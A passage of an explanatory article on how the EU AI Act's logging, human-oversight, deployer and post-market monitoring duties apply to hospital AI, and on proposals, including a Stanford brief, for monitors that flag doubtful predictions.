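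The exemption could also discourage improvements. If adding a confidence score counted as a significant design change, a vendor that added one would have to bring the whole product into compliance.

The dates may move again, although the law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the final text sets fixed dates rather than the conditional start the European Commission had proposed. The easiest way for manufacturers to show compliance is to follow official standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, lists only one, on quality management, as published by October 2026. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

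### Matching the duties to a check

The Act calls the company that supplies an AI system the provider and the hospital that uses it the deployer.

| Article | Main duty | What a prediction-level check could supply | What else it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can record events automatically | A record of each flag beside the output | Evidence of whether the output was right |
| 14 | People can oversee the system effectively | A warning about a doubtful output | Training, time and authority to override it |
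| 26 | The hospital assigns oversight and monitors the system | A reason to investigate when flags increase | Someone to investigate and decide whether to stop |
| 72 | The provider monitors performance throughout the product's life | Flag rates and a list of doubtful cases | Labelled cases, including ones without flags |

The logging rules set no detailed minimum for medical AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* shows that the system must record events that help identify risks and support monitoring. The rules list specific items to record only for certain biometric systems. A medical AI's log could therefore meet the duty without including the correct diagnosis or any measure of confidence. To reconstruct a case later, a hospital with a monitor would need a record of the AI's output, the monitor's flag, the versions of both programs, and whether the radiologist saw the flag before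 signing the report.

Hospitals must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That is long enough to learn whether a sepsis prediction was right, but it may be too short for cancer screening, where a missed tumor can take a year or more to be found. A hospital that wants to use later diagnoses to evaluate a monitor should keep its logs longer, if data protection law allows.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can detect anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret outputs correctly, override them and stop the system. The provider can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the hospital to take, so a monitor could be either. The article does not require the product to show how doubtful each output is.

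Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, since clinicians in experiments accepted wrong outputs even when they came with a warning. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, also points out that the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between providers and deployers. A provider can explain the risk in its instructions, but the hospital, as deployer, decides how many scans a radiologist must read per hour. A monitor can worsen the bias if radiologists treat a green signal as confirmation that a prediction is correct. Staff training should therefore cover what the monitor misses as well as what its colors mean.

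The European Commission's *Article 26* requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Hospitals must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, so this duty is only as specific as those instructions. They must ensure that any input data they control is relevant and representative for the system's purpose. A program that rejects scans of the wrong body part would help with this.

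If a hospital has reason to think that using a system as instructed may present a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. A single flag would not normally justify this, but an unusual number of flags could be a reason to investigate. At 5% prevalence, the Stanford monitor would raise about 30 flags per 1,000 head CTs. In a hospital that performs 1,000 a month, the monthly count would vary by chance between about 20 and 41 in 19 months out of 20. If it rose to 60, someone should read a sample of the flagged and unflagged scans that week. The cause could be a fault in the detector or the monitor, or a change in patients that had not affected the accuracy of either.

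The hospital would also need evidence that someone had acted. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says an organizational chart is not enough. It recommends naming the reviewer and documenting their authority, the trigger for intervention, the escalation route and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. A monitor can provide the trigger and part of the record.

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyze performance data throughout a system's life. The data may come from hospitals or other sources. A provider that received only the cases a monitor flagged would not see the errors the monitor missed, and would get a distorted picture of performance. Where relevant, providers must also analyze how their product interacts with other AI systems, which could include a monitor. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6*, a summary of official guidance,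 lists such interactions among the things to monitor after sale, along with logs and feedback from hospitals.

The Commission may still limit some of the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where device law already gives equal or better protection. Those articles cover logging and human oversight, but not hospitals' duties or monitoring after sale. Article 72 separately lets manufacturers add AI monitoring to the plans they already have under device law.

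Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, cite an EU-commissioned study in which only 26% of the hospital representatives surveyed felt prepared for the new duties. Their concerns included cost and logistics. Fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The postponement gives hospitals time to start with inexpensive measures, such as listing their AI products and naming someone responsible for each.

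### Rules for the monitor in Europe

A monitor may also count as a high-risk system. One sold to advise clinicians about diagnoses will probably fall into class IIa or higher and need its own logs, oversight measures and monitoring plan. A hospital that builds a monitor for its own use could avoid the high-risk duties, because in-house devices are usually exempt.

This favors large hospitals with their own AI teams. Small hospitals would benefit most from sharing a monitor, but a monitor that one hospital supplied to others might no longer count as an in-house device.

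### The Stanford proposal

In a policy brief of May 2026, Fang and colleagues recommend that policymakers consider making vendors enable performance monitoring as a condition of deployment. They prefer this to regulating each application after the fact. They propose three further measures:

- A vendor with several AI applications would designate at least one core system to enforce safety standards across all of them.
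- An independent body would oversee monitoring after deployment, since vendors are often reluctant to reveal how their models work.
- For radiology, the ACR could do this as part of accreditation, and other professional groups could do the same in their fields.

Involving vendors makes sense because a hospital cannot check an output that a product does not export, and it has little power to change a product that it shares with hundreds of other customers. However, the brief does not define "enable". Vendors could be required only to release their outputs in a usable format, or to supply a working monitor for every product.

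The second requirement would be expensive because each task would need its own set of labelled scans, and labelling one set could take about 383 hours. Vendors would probably pass this cost on to hospitals, but if 100 hospitals shared it, each would cover less than four hours of labelling. According to the brief, hospitals with little capacity for labelling or computing may struggle to adopt the method.

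Small hospitals would also find it hard to tell whether a monitor worked on their own patients. If 5% of head CTs show a bleed and the detector finds 90% of them, it misses one bleed in every 200 scans. If the monitor flags about 20% of the missed bleeds, estimating that share to within 10 percentage points takes about 62 missed bleeds, or 12,400 scans with reliable ground truth. A hospital that performs 2,000 head CTs a year would need more than six years to collect them. Twenty such hospitals would need less than four months, which is a good argument for pooling cases in registries.

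A vendor that supplies its own monitor has a conflict of interest, because every flag is a sign that its product may be wrong. The vendor could set the cut-off so that flags are rare. It might also train the monitor and the product on the same scans, and both might then miss the same bleeds. Designating one of the vendor's own products as the core system would not solve this, and it is unclear how one application could check others that perform different tasks.

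An independent certifier could address the conflict by testing monitors on scans that vendors had never seen and publishing the share of errors flagged and the rate of false alarms. The ACR has the expertise to do this, but its accreditation program evaluates imaging facilities, so it could influence vendors only through the facilities that buy from them. ACR certification also would not cover sepsis alerts or AI-written discharge summaries.

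A monitor approved by the certifier would still need local checks, because it can fail when the scanners or patients change. A second monitor added to watch the first could fail in the same way, so a person eventually has to compare a sample of outputs, including unflagged ones, with the best available evidence of the right answer.

A narrower requirement would avoid most of these objections. For each case, vendors would have to export the output, any confidence score the model calculates, the software version and a notice if processing failed. Hospitals could then choose their own monitor, send the data to a registry or review a sample by hand. Failure notices matter because, as the brief acknowledges, uncertainty is only one part of oversight, and poor images or flawed input data can also cause errors.

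Products that write text would have to export different information. Ko (2026) emphasizes calibration, thresholds, drift and the number of alerts for predictive AI. Its priorities for generative AI include tracing statements to their sources, controlling hallucinations and limiting what the software can write directly into the record. The vendor of a summarizing tool could therefore export the passages of the record that the tool used for each statement, to help a checker or doctor verify the statement.

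### Which oversight questions a check can answer

A flag rate is an unreliable measure of fairness. Suppose a model makes 40 errors among 1,000 younger patients and 80 among 1,000 older ones. If the monitor catches 20 errors and raises 20 false alarms in each group, both groups have 40 flags, even though the model is wrong twice as often for older patients. This could happen in practice, since the Stanford monitor's performance differed by gender, age and race.

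Even with ground truth, people have to decide what fairness means. Palama and colleagues list several measures, including equalized odds, which requires equal sensitivity and specificity across groups, and predictive parity, which requires equal predictive values. A model can satisfy one and fail the other. For example, if sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 95% in two groups, the positive predictive value is 49% in a group with 5% prevalence and 82% in a group with 20% prevalence. Palama and colleagues recommend resolving such conflicts by choosing the option that causes the least clinical harm. They want technical teams to measure bias and clinical governance bodies to decide what to do about it.

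Responsibility also depends on decisions people make in advance. Palama and colleagues treat it as shared among developers, hospitals and clinicians, with set routes for escalating problems. A stored flag can show that a warning appeared, but not whether the radiologist should have acted on it or whether the hospital had allowed enough time to do so.

| Oversight question | Does a prediction-level check answer it? | What the check provides | What else is necessary |
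|---|---|---|---|
| Was this output doubtful? | Answers it, within the monitor's limits | A flag or confidence score for this patient | Local tests of how often flags are right and how many errors they miss |
| Was it wrong? | Contributes | A reason to look again | An expert's reading or a later diagnosis |
| Is the model getting worse? | Contributes | A change in the flag rate, which may be an early sign | A labelled sample from each period, including unflagged cases |
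| Is it fair across groups? | Contributes a little | Flag rates for each group | Error rates for each group, for both the model and the monitor |
| Did it help patients? | Leaves it untouched | Nothing direct | A comparison of patients' outcomes with and without the AI |
| Who is responsible? | Leaves it untouched | A record of what the clinician saw | Laws, contracts and named people with authority to act |
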